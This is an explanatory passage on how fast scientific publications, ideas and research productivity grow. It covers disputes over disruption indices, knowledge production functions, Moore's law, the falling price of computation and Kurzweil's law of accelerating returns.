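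The early figures are also uncertain, because only one of the four databases, Dimensions, has real data from before 1800. Microsoft Academic starts in 1800, Scopus in 1861 and the Web of Science in 1900, and the researchers filled the gaps in these series with statistical estimates. The standard error of the first slope is a quarter of the slope, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about 16 to 50 years.

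Splitting the data by field shows the limits of the method. For the life sciences, the supplement gives a doubling time of just under 15 years since 1940. For the physical and technical sciences, the slope since 1943 implies about 12 years. But the physical sciences literature also appears to have doubled every 3.1 years between 1793 and 1809, which the researchers do not explain, and its cumulative total appears to shrink by almost 3 per cent a year between 1936 and 1943. A cumulative total cannot shrink, so the decline must come from noise or from the fitting. The estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the safe reading is that growth nearly stopped during the war.

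### What happened to the ceiling

Price expected growth to slow from about 1950, but in the four-database count the last change in the growth rate, in 1952, was an increase. At 5.08 per cent a year, the cumulative literature grew about 26-fold between 1952 and 2018, so any limit on its size was far above the level of the 1950s. *The Science of Impact* reaches the same conclusion from the Web of Science alone, where the number of papers doubled roughly every 12 years for over a century, interrupted only by the two world wars.

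World totals are not quite a fair test, because Price allowed that developing countries might keep them growing. His firm prediction was for the leading scientific nations, and the supplement by Bornmann and colleagues gives separate figures for one of these, Britain. British publications doubled every 19 years between 1844 and 1927, every 11 years from 1948 to 1959, every 9 years from 1959 to 1983, and every 11 or 12 years after 1983. Growth therefore slowed at about the time Price predicted a breakdown, but it was still faster than at any time between 1844 and 1948. These figures don't show whether his prediction held for the United States or the Soviet Union, and they count only papers, while Price was also writing about researchers.

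Price's general argument still holds, because the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population for ever, even if the limit comes later than he expected. But he got the timing wrong in the way Sandberg and colleagues describe, by placing the turning point close to his own present. He wasn't the first to be misled by such a projection. In 1944 the American librarian Fremont Rider extrapolated the growth of Yale's library to 200 million volumes in 2040, on more than 6,000 miles of shelves, with over six thousand people to catalogue the new arrivals.

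### Why the two studies differ by a factor of two

The first study's figure of 8.13 per cent is about twice the second's 4.10 per cent. Both studies have the same lead author, who can therefore be cited for either a rapid or a modest figure. The methods behind the two figures differ in four ways.

For the reason already given, the largest source of the difference between the two estimates is probably that one counts references and the other counts publications. The period also matters, because the 8.13 per cent rate covers 1926 to 2000, while the 4.10 per cent rate covers three and a half centuries, including the slow start. Over roughly the same decades, the rates are about 8 and 5 per cent.

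Then there is the difference between a flow and a stock. The first study used annual numbers, the second cumulative ones. When annual output speeds up, the cumulative total follows with a delay, which lowers the second figure. There is an opposite effect as well. A database that starts in 1900 opens empty, like the library in the first section, and an empty stock grows very fast at first. If annual output grows at a continuous rate g, the stock after t years grows at

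g / (1 − e^(−gt))

When g is 3 per cent, the stock is still growing at 3.9 per cent after fifty years. Bornmann and colleagues dropped the first five years of each series, which removes only the worst of this distortion, so their post-war rate may be somewhat too high.

Coverage is the most awkward difference because it can raise or lower the estimated growth rate. A database grows when researchers publish more and also when its owner adds journals. Bornmann and Mutz cite an analysis by Michels and Schmoch that separated these two causes in the Web of Science for 2000 to 2008. The number of articles rose by 34 per cent, but growth in science alone would have raised it by only 17 per cent. The first figure implies a doubling time of 19 years, and the second implies 35.

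Other researchers have argued the reverse, that the Science Citation Index, the core of the Web of Science, captured a shrinking share of the literature and so understated its growth. Testa (2010), writing for the company that then owned the index, replied in *Thomson Reuters response to Larsen & von Ins (in press)* that the critics had used a deliberately small selection of high-impact and regional journals when they should have used the expanded version. He had a commercial interest in the answer, but the distinction is real, because a selective index measures the growth of the journals it selects rather than of the whole literature.

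Publication counts since the Second World War give a doubling time of between 12 and 24 years, depending on the database. The best single estimate is 14 years, because it draws on four databases. The nine-year figure is the doubling time for references, so it shouldn't be quoted for papers.

### Output in the 2020s

More recent official counts continue the trend. The US National Science Foundation, using the Scopus database, counted about 3.3 million science and engineering articles and conference papers for 2022, nearly 60 per cent more than for 2012. At that rate, annual output doubles in about 15 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the last weeks of 2022, too late for AI writing tools to have affected this count.

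In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi and colleagues measured how using language models affected authors' output. They studied about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). They built a detector that compares the wording of an abstract with human and machine-written examples. They then compared how many papers authors posted after their first apparently machine-assisted abstract with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using a language model. Output rose by about a third on arXiv and by more than half on the other two servers.

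These effects are large, but the design can't fully establish cause. An author about to post several papers has more chances of being flagged, and may use a language model because there is so much to write. The detector also misses people who thoroughly edit the model's text.

Even if the whole effect is causal, it is a one-time rise in output, not a lasting increase in its growth rate. If every researcher began to publish a third more, the cumulative literature would grow by a little under 7 per cent a year instead of about 5. If the number of papers published each year then went back to growing as before, the growth of the cumulative literature would drift back to 5 per cent. A lasting change in the doubling time would require language models to raise output per researcher repeatedly, which would be new, since output per scientist did not rise in the twentieth century.

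Some of the growth comes from fraud. Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or low-quality manuscripts. In *The Entities Enabling Scientific Fraud at Scale Are Large, Resilient, and Growing Rapidly* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubled every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted articles and every 15 years for all articles. They also found that 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE* had handled about 1.3 per cent of its articles but some 30 per cent of those it later retracted.

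A doubling time of 1.5 years means growth of 59 per cent a year, the fastest rate in this section, but from a small base. If paper mills produced 1 per cent of a year's articles, growth at that pace would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the next year's growth in total output. The count covers suspected paper-mill articles, and investigators have been searching harder and with better tools, so part of the increase may reflect better detection. On the other hand, the count omits fakes that no one has noticed.

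## Growth in papers compared with growth in ideas

The scientific literature has doubled about every 14 years since the 1950s. Knowledge has doubled as fast only if the average new paper adds as much as the average old one did. Several groups have tried to check this by measuring ideas more directly, and most found that ideas grew more slowly than papers, although some of their measures are questionable.

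### Distinct phrases in titles

Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, counted the concepts in the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. Her program cut each title into phrases at punctuation marks and at general words such as "using" or "study". It kept only the last three words of a long phrase, so every variety of scanning tunneling microscopy counted as one concept. She counted the different phrases in each batch of 10,000 phrases, which came from roughly 3,000 articles. The fixed batch size matters because a longer list of titles contains more distinct phrases even if science has not broadened.

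In recent decades, the number of papers published each year doubled every 16 years in physics, 12 in astronomy and 19 in biomedicine. Over the whole period, it rose between a hundredfold and a thousandfold, while the number of distinct phrases per batch grew roughly linearly and only by a factor of a few. In physics, output fell to a fifth during the Second World War, but the range of topics did not narrow. In the 1970s, output stagnated while the range of topics grew faster than at any other time.

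This is good evidence that the number of papers is a poor guide to the breadth of a field. It is much weaker evidence about the growth of knowledge, because a batch of 10,000 phrases can contain at most 10,000 different ones, so the count could never keep doubling. The count measures how varied the ideas in each batch are, not how many ideas have accumulated. Milojević also removes the growth in volume by fixing the batch size, then compares the result with that growth. She does not equate phrases with knowledge. She argues that linear growth fits the breadth of textbooks and graduate courses, but a course has to fit into a few years however much there is to know.

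The pattern also holds in computational linguistics, where the number of papers grew exponentially while the number of distinct concepts per batch of papers rose slowly. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) measured this with a method that gave less weight to phrases that had already appeared in many papers.

Milojević also found that papers by large teams cover a narrower range of ideas. In physics and astronomy, a batch of papers by teams of about 60 authors covered only 60 per cent of the range of a batch by single authors. AI tools may have a similar effect. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a January 2026 *Nature* study of 41 million papers. In that study, scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Scientists who adopt AI may also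 differ from others in other ways, so the threefold difference may not be due to the tools alone.

### Papers that break with earlier work

A count of phrases gives a minor variation the same weight as a new theory. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, tried instead to measure how much a piece of work changes its field. They examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with the CD index, which is based on the idea that if a paper makes older work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the works it built on.

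To score a paper, take everything published in the following five years that cites the paper or any of its references. Let F be the number of these later works that cite only the paper, R the number that cite only its references, and B the number that cite both. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1, for work that only consolidates earlier work, to 1, for work that completely displaces it. In an example from slides by Park and colleagues, F is 3, B is 2 and R is 1, so the score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

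According to the summary in *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026), the average score fell by around 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010, to almost zero. Yet the number of highly disruptive works published each year stayed roughly constant. If that is right, the total number of breakthroughs grows linearly, like the library that receives 100 papers every year, while the literature grows exponentially.

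The main objection concerns papers with no recorded references. For these, B and R are both zero, so a single later citation gives a perfect score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with this score in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the published histograms, but the averages included them. They checked the originals of 100 papers and 100 patents that had a perfect score and no recorded references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Missing references are more common in older records, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. Without the perfect scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

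A small share of bad records can do this because most scores are close to zero. Papers with a perfect score made up 4.3 per cent of the sample, which added 0.043 to its average. Park and colleagues put the average score at 0.040. If both figures describe the same papers, the rest of the sample averages about zero.

In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025), the original team ran the critics' regression, which adjusts for papers without references. The score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. The team also criticized SciSciNet, the open database from which the critics had drawn their 100 papers. About a fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and the database included obituaries and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss, which would not be expected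 to cite earlier work. Of the critics' 100 papers, 48 were also in the Web of Science, the source of the original result, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

The critics' 93 per cent is indeed weak evidence about errors in the Web of Science, but the reply does not restore the original decline. The regression table in *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), the preprint of the disputed study, shows a fall of about 0.15 by 1959. After the critics' adjustment, the fall is roughly half that, spread over 65 years instead of 14. A real decline is still likely, but the 90 per cent figure is too uncertain to quote without a caveat.

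*Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. By then the critics had softened the claim in their title from artefacts "are the hidden drivers" of the decline to artefacts "can partially drive" it. Their university, Vrije Universiteit Brussel, still announced that almost the entire decline disappears, but it quoted one of the critics saying that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was unresolved but that there were signs of a compromise.

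The index has another problem that better records won't fix. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) point to citation inflation, in which researchers publish more papers and each paper has more to cite. A later paper is then more likely to cite at least one of any given paper's references, which lowers the score even if the nature of discovery has not changed. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggests that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015.

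Park and colleagues answer that nearly 100 studies have found a decline. Studies that use the same index share its faults, however, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, includes a 2017 study of US patents that Funk co-wrote and that uses the same index. Studies that don't use citations, such as those that analyse the wording of texts, are stronger evidence. Several others found rising disruptiveness in young fields, including AI, so a decline across science as a whole need not apply to AI research, the field that matters most for AI progress.

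Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) offer a reason why more papers might bring fewer new ideas into use. In a study of 90 million papers, they found that citations in large fields go disproportionately to papers that are already well known, and that new papers rarely displace them. They suggest that researchers who can't read everything rely on familiar work, so good ideas may still appear but go unnoticed.

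### How much progress a researcher produces

Economists avoid papers and citations altogether by comparing research effort with the technology that results. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the central quantity is

research productivity = growth rate of technology / number of researchers

Suppose 100 plant breeders raise a crop's yield by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later it takes 200 breeders to achieve the same growth. Research productivity has halved, even though yields are growing just as fast.

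Bloom and colleagues measured technology in the US economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that higher pay would not count as more research. Since the 1930s the number of researchers has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The second figure is larger because growth in total factor productivity also slowed, by a factor of about 1.8 (41 / 23).

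To check whether this was true only of the economy as a whole, they repeated the calculation for particular technologies.

| Case | Measure of progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | Total factor productivity | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistor density | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| New medicines since 1970 | New drugs approved | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
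| Maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat | Yield per acre | Up | Down about 5% a year |

The best-known result is for chips. Transistor density kept doubling about every two years, the pattern called Moore's law, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that pace grew 18-fold. The number of researchers therefore doubled about four times while density doubled about 21 times. If that growth was even, each doubling of density required about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before (18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14).

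Bloom and colleagues also found that, between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer fell from more than eight to just over one. This is a cruder measure than transistor density because trials do not all aim at the same kind of gain, but it also shows research becoming less productive.

More recent US figures fit the pattern. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, reports that output per person grew about 2.5 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, 2 per cent from 1974 to 1999 and 1.4 per cent since 2000. At those rates, it doubles in about 28, 35 and 50 years respectively. Meanwhile, the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s. Ritter emphasises that Bloom and colleagues measured a slowdown but not its cause. Easy discoveries may have run out, or researchers may need longer training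 to reach the frontier. According to Ritter, the White House science office instead blames universities and funding agencies.

### The knowledge production function

A knowledge production function relates the rate of new ideas to the number of researchers and the ideas already held. Economists usually write it as

dA/dt = c L^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, which economists usually measure by the level of technology, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ideas add to it. L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the scale.

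The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers helps. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. With λ below 1, they produce less than twice as many, for example because two teams make the same discovery.

The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find, as when a better microscope speeds up biology. If φ is negative, old ideas make new ones harder to find, because the remaining problems are harder. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel.

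To find the growth rate of ideas, g, divide both sides by A:

g = c L^λ A^(φ − 1)

For g to stay constant, the right-hand side must stay constant too. If researchers grow at the rate n, then L^λ grows at λn, while A^(φ − 1) grows at (φ − 1)g. The two rates must add up to zero:

λn + (φ − 1)g = 0, so g = λn / (1 − φ)

This holds only if φ is below 1, in which case growth also settles at this rate. If ideas grow faster than this, A^(φ − 1) falls faster than L^λ rises, so g falls.

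With φ = 1, A drops out of the equation and g depends only on the number of researchers, so doubling that number would permanently speed up growth. Paul Romer's Nobel Prize-winning model works this way. Ritter considers the model's prediction completely refuted by postwar American data, because the number of researchers rose and growth did not.

For the US economy, the figures in Bloom and colleagues imply a φ of roughly −2 if λ is 1. Take those values and let the number of researchers grow 4 per cent a year (all rates here are continuous, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate):

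g = (1 × 4%) / (1 + 2) = 1.33%

The number of ideas then doubles about every 52 years, and the number of researchers about every 17. If each researcher publishes at a constant pace, the number of papers also doubles about every 17 years, which is close to the long-run doubling time for scientific publications. The literature would double three times, growing eightfold, for each doubling of ideas.

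Ideas still grow exponentially in this example, even though research productivity falls by 4 per cent a year. People often read "ideas are getting harder to find" as a claim that progress must stop, but the equation has no such implication as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. What happens if it stops growing is another matter. Suppose L becomes constant when ideas are growing at 1.33 per cent a year. After t years,

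A(t) = A₀(1 + 0.04t)^(1/3)

The next doubling takes 175 years instead of 52, and the one after that takes 1,400. Price pointed out that the population limits the number of researchers. With these values, exponential growth in ideas must therefore eventually end, unless something other than people, such as AI systems, can do the research.

The same equation gives a very different φ for computer chips. Chip density grew about 35 per cent a year and the number of researchers about 6.7 per cent. With λ = 1, 1 − φ is 6.7 / 35, or 0.19, so φ is about 0.8. Existing chip technology helped researchers a great deal, though not quite enough for a fixed number of them to keep density growing at a steady rate. The same growth in research effort therefore produces very different rates of progress in different fields, and a φ estimated for the whole economy is a poor guide to any one technology.

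### The case against the pessimistic reading

Productivity statistics may miss much of what research achieves, but not enough for research productivity to have stayed constant. A phone now does the work of a camera and a map, and many of its services are free and barely show up in output. If statisticians miss more of this value than they used to, growth has slowed less than the figures suggest. But for research productivity to have stayed constant, growth would have had to rise 23-fold along with the number of researchers, say from 2 per cent a year to 46 per cent, and nobody thinks the economy has grown nearly that fast. Crop yields and transistor density are measured without price statistics, so this problem doesn't affect them.

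Research effort may also be overcounted. Companies can label routine development as research, and chip researchers work on speed and power consumption as well as density. More researchers may also be working on more products, with each product improving as efficiently as before. Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies partly to address this possibility. Overcounting could explain the whole chip result only if 17 of every 18 researchers counted in 2014 were irrelevant to density and none of those counted in 1971 were. But it could explain part of the fall in research productivity, and so could crowding. If λ is 0.5, an 18-fold increase in researchers produces only a 4.2-fold increase in ideas, and much of the apparent increase in difficulty is duplicated work.

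The most serious recent challenge to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which compared US firms' research spending, patents and growth over more than four decades. Patents per unit of research input rose on average, and an earlier version of the paper found little evidence of a decline even in high-quality patenting. But once the researchers accounted for growth in firms' patents, they found that the firms' own growth had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas aren't getting harder to find* likewise suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

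If patents are a fair count of ideas, the estimate of φ changes, because a constant number of patents per researcher corresponds to λ = 1 and φ = 0. Ideas would then grow as fast as researchers and double every 17 years in the example above, not every 52. But a patent is a legal right, and firms can take out more of them to keep rivals away without having more ideas. The findings also don't contradict the measurements by Bloom and colleagues, who counted improvements in technology, not inventions. Both can be true if each invention now improves technology less, which would still slow technological progress.

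Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as constant progress, but Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. If researchers added the same absolute amount to technology every year, research productivity would fall by their measure simply because the total had grown. For the US economy, the choice of measure makes a moderate difference. If total factor productivity grew 1.5 per cent a year for 80 years, it rose 3.3-fold, and the absolute gain per researcher fell by a factor of about 12, compared with 41 for the percentage gain.

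Whether chip researchers became more or less productive depends on the unit used to measure their output. Transistor density grew by 35 per cent a year between 1971 and 2014, a more than three-million-fold increase. The average chip researcher in 2014 therefore added over 100,000 times as many transistors to a given area each year as one in 1971, but contributed an eighteenth as much to the percentage growth rate.

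*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a forum post, accepts that exponential growth in ideas needs exponentially growing effort, but argues that people have also become better at finding ideas. The post points out that growth has accelerated over most of history and treats the slowdown of the last 50 years as an exception. The long acceleration is compatible with a negative φ, because the number of people able to do research also grew faster and faster. Whether the acceleration resumes depends on how quickly research effort can grow.

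## Moore's law and the falling price of computation

Bloom and colleagues could study progress in chips because transistor density had doubled so regularly for so long. People who expect exponential progress in AI often start from this same trend, known as Moore's law. Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, but AI developers buy computation. The speed of computation and the amount a dollar buys have had their own doubling times.

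### What Moore predicted

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. An integrated circuit combines transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, so each component gets cheaper. But a single defect can ruin the whole circuit, so manufacturers have to throw away more circuits as the number of components on each rises. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a certain number of components.

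In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the number of components per circuit that minimized the cost per component at 50, and wrote that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, which implies a doubling every 14 months until 1970 and every ten months after that. The evidence was thin, since he had drawn a line through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*.

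Ten years later the forecast had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth into three parts. He now counted the components on the most complex circuits for sale, instead of the number of components per circuit that minimized the cost of each component. The doubling times in the table follow from his figures.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doubling time |
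|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 3.7 years |
| Finer lines and spacing | 32-fold | 3.2 years |
| "Cleverness" in circuit and device design | about 100-fold | 2.4 years |
| All three together | about 65,000-fold | 1 year |

Cleverness had contributed most, largely by filling the chip with working components instead of wiring and insulation. Moore expected it to contribute at most another factor of four, because little wasted space was left. He saw no reason for the other two factors to slow down. Together, those two had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components would double about every two years.

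That forecast lasted much longer than the first. Our World in Data finds that transistor counts have doubled roughly every two years for more than half a century. Still, Mollick (2006) finds it odd that people have called Moore's law "the only stable ruler" for companies when Moore had to change it after ten years.

The often-quoted doubling time of 18 months is in neither of Moore's papers. It fits measures of computing better than counts of transistors. Our World in Data gives 18 months for the capacity of computers from 1975 to 2009, and Hilbert and López found that the world's computing capacity grew by 58 per cent a year, which also means doubling about every 18 months.

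### From pen and paper to the microprocessor

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated how much faster and cheaper computation has become since people did it by hand. No single test suits both a Victorian clerk and a modern processor, so he linked several. His unit is the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

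Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add. Nordhaus compared them by how long an addition took and assumed that they multiplied by adding repeatedly. In a 1909 test by Burroughs, an adding-machine maker, a clerk with a machine was six times as fast as one without. For computers from the war until about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula that also includes memory and the time to read in data and print results. For later computers he used benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that included file compression and chess. To get a price, he added the yearly cost of owning a machine to the cost of operating it and adjusted for inflation.

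A chain of different tests can drift, with a small error at each link. Nordhaus checked his by having an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. He compared the result directly with calculation by hand, using a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator is an estimate of how much information one operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, with seven additions for every multiplication, which is 16 seconds for a person. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this formula and 410 billion times by the chained index. The chained index therefore drifted little for arithmetic, but this check can't cover tasks that no clerk could have attempted.

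Between 1850 and 2006, the price of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, halving every 3.6 years on average. Up to 1945 it fell by only 0.6 per cent a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no fall at all. Since then it has always halved faster than every 3.6 years. Nordhaus's best estimate for the break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data about as well. The rapid fall therefore began with relays and vacuum tubes, about twenty years before Moore's paper.

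Nordhaus also reports the speed, price and clock rate of the median machine in each period. The clock rate is the number of steps a processor takes per second. Processors can do more or less work in each step, so clock rate and computing speed can grow at different rates. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in years.

| Periods compared | Computations per second | Clock rate | Computations per dollar |
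|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 3.6 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 1940s to 1950s | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950s to 1960s | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 1960s to 1970s | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 1970s to 1980s | 8.8 | 17 | 2.4 |
| 1980s to 1990s | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median computer hardly got faster, but computation kept getting cheaper. The median computer's memory halved, which suggests that small personal computers had joined the large machines in the sample. Nordhaus couldn't explain why growth slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

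He also found that computing power grew 18 per cent a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001. But he thought Moore had revised the doubling time to 18 months in 1975. Moore actually gave two years, which makes the gap nearer 30 per cent.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

For decades, smaller transistors were also faster ones. Moore had noted in 1965 that a shrunken circuit can run faster on the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule that engineers call Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

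C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it has to move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor. C then falls by k and V² by k², while f can rise by k, so each transistor uses k² times less power. The same area now holds k² times as many transistors, and the heat it gives off doesn't change. Every new generation of chips therefore brought more transistors and a higher clock rate without running hotter.

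In the mid-2000s this stopped working. Transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off, so engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. If V stays fixed and f still rises by a factor of k, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per unit of area rises by a factor of k². Since each generation fits twice as many transistors in the same area, the heat doubles every generation. Manufacturers stopped raising clock rates and used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip.

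Clock rates stopped following their earlier trend. If the clock rate of a 3-gigahertz processor from 2005 had grown at the last rate in Nordhaus's table, it would have exceeded 700 gigahertz by 2025. Ordinary processors still run at a few gigahertz. The number of transistors kept growing, but programs now benefited only if their work could be split into parts that run at the same time. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which is easy to split up this way.

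*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) takes new types of chips and cloud computing into account and finds that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly after growth in clock rates slowed. The decline has slowed only since the mid-2010s.

Epoch AI measured how much AI chip performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided the combined computing performance of the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. Performance per dollar grew 49 per cent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years).

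Performance per dollar grew only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the market leader, Nvidia. An exponential curve fits such uneven growth badly, so the estimated doubling time depends on the method. Comparing only the first and last quarters, which differ by a factor of 2.5, gives 2.1 years instead of 1.7. A longer comparison supports the shorter figure. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, or one doubling every 1.7 years.

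Epoch AI uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet, which real programs rarely reach. It measures cost as the price the owner pays, which includes Nvidia's profit for Nvidia's customers, while Google and Amazon get their own chips at close to the cost of production. The measured growth rate would therefore change if Nvidia cut its margin or Google's chips gained market share, even if the technology stayed the same.

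Performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, while the training compute of leading language models doubles about four times as fast, so cheaper chips can't account for most of the growth in training compute.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In 2001 Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, turned the history of computing into a general theory of progress. He has since restated it several times. The argument runs:

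1. People use the methods that one stage of technology produces to create the next stage, so progress feeds on itself.
2. Each particular technology follows an S-curve.
3. When one technology levels off, another takes over.
4. Therefore progress as a whole grows exponentially or faster.

The first line comes from *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004), which applies it to biological evolution as well as technology. For computing, *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002) lists five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil expects the sixth to be three-dimensional chips. From this he predicts, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts, that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. By 2045 he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence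 a billionfold by merging with machines, an event he calls the Singularity.

Line 4 doesn't follow from the first three. Suppose the ceiling of each S-curve is m times as high as the last one, and a new technology takes over every D years. The whole series then grows by a factor of m every D years, so its doubling time is

T = D ln 2 / ln m

If each technology lasts 15 years (D) and raises the ceiling a thousandfold (m), the doubling time T is 1.5 years. If the next one lasts 30 years, T is three years. Growth across the series is exponential only if D and m stay constant, and it accelerates only if D shrinks or m grows. How D and m change is an empirical question that positive feedback alone doesn't settle. Ge and colleagues used the same picture of successive technologies to conclude that growth in AI may stop.

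The feedback in line 1 is real, since chip designers use computers to design chips, but it may be too weak. According to figures from Bloom and colleagues, each doubling of chip density still took more researchers than the one before.

Kurzweil goes further, claiming that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. If so, the quantity follows the same type of curve as Ord's dA/dt = A log(A), which stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's law therefore lacks the point that the word "singularity" suggests, where a mathematical function breaks down.

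Nordhaus's series is a fair test of the computing part of Kurzweil's claim, because he collected far more machines than the 49 "famous" devices on Kurzweil's graph and had no such theory to defend. It supports Kurzweil on the important point that computation was getting cheaper rapidly well before the integrated circuit and continued to do so through the change from vacuum tubes to transistors. Over the whole century, growth was also faster than exponential.

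The details fit less well. For decades before World War II, one mechanical device replaced another while the price of computation barely moved. The acceleration then came in two steps, in the mid-1940s and the mid-1980s, with a slowdown between them. The second step did not come from a new technology taking over, since computers already ran on microprocessors by then. The doubling time has not kept shrinking either. It was 0.9 years in 1985–95 and 1.1 years in 1995–2006, and it is now 1.7 years for AI chips. The last figure covers chips rather than whole computers, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton found.

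Critics have accused Kurzweil of choosing his evidence. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he was picking points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more points only makes the trend clearer, and asked whether anyone thinks a calculating device from 1901 offered better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, and Nordhaus's larger sample supports it.

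*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects to another kind of selection, that Kurzweil plots technologies that improved exponentially and leaves out those that did not. The review gives no examples, but Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the costs of 66 technologies and found no statistically significant improvement in 13 of them. Nuclear electricity became more expensive, and coal cost about as much as in 1890 after adjusting for inflation.

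Among the 53 technologies that improved, the median cost fell by about 7 per cent a year, halving every ten years. Only five improved by more than 12 per cent a year: transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. Farmer and Lafond took whatever data they could find, so their sample is not representative. Even so, computing's rate of progress looks like an exception and a poor basis for a law about technology in general.

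In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves raised a further objection, that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they thought people could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it or building something equivalent from scratch. They considered a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045.

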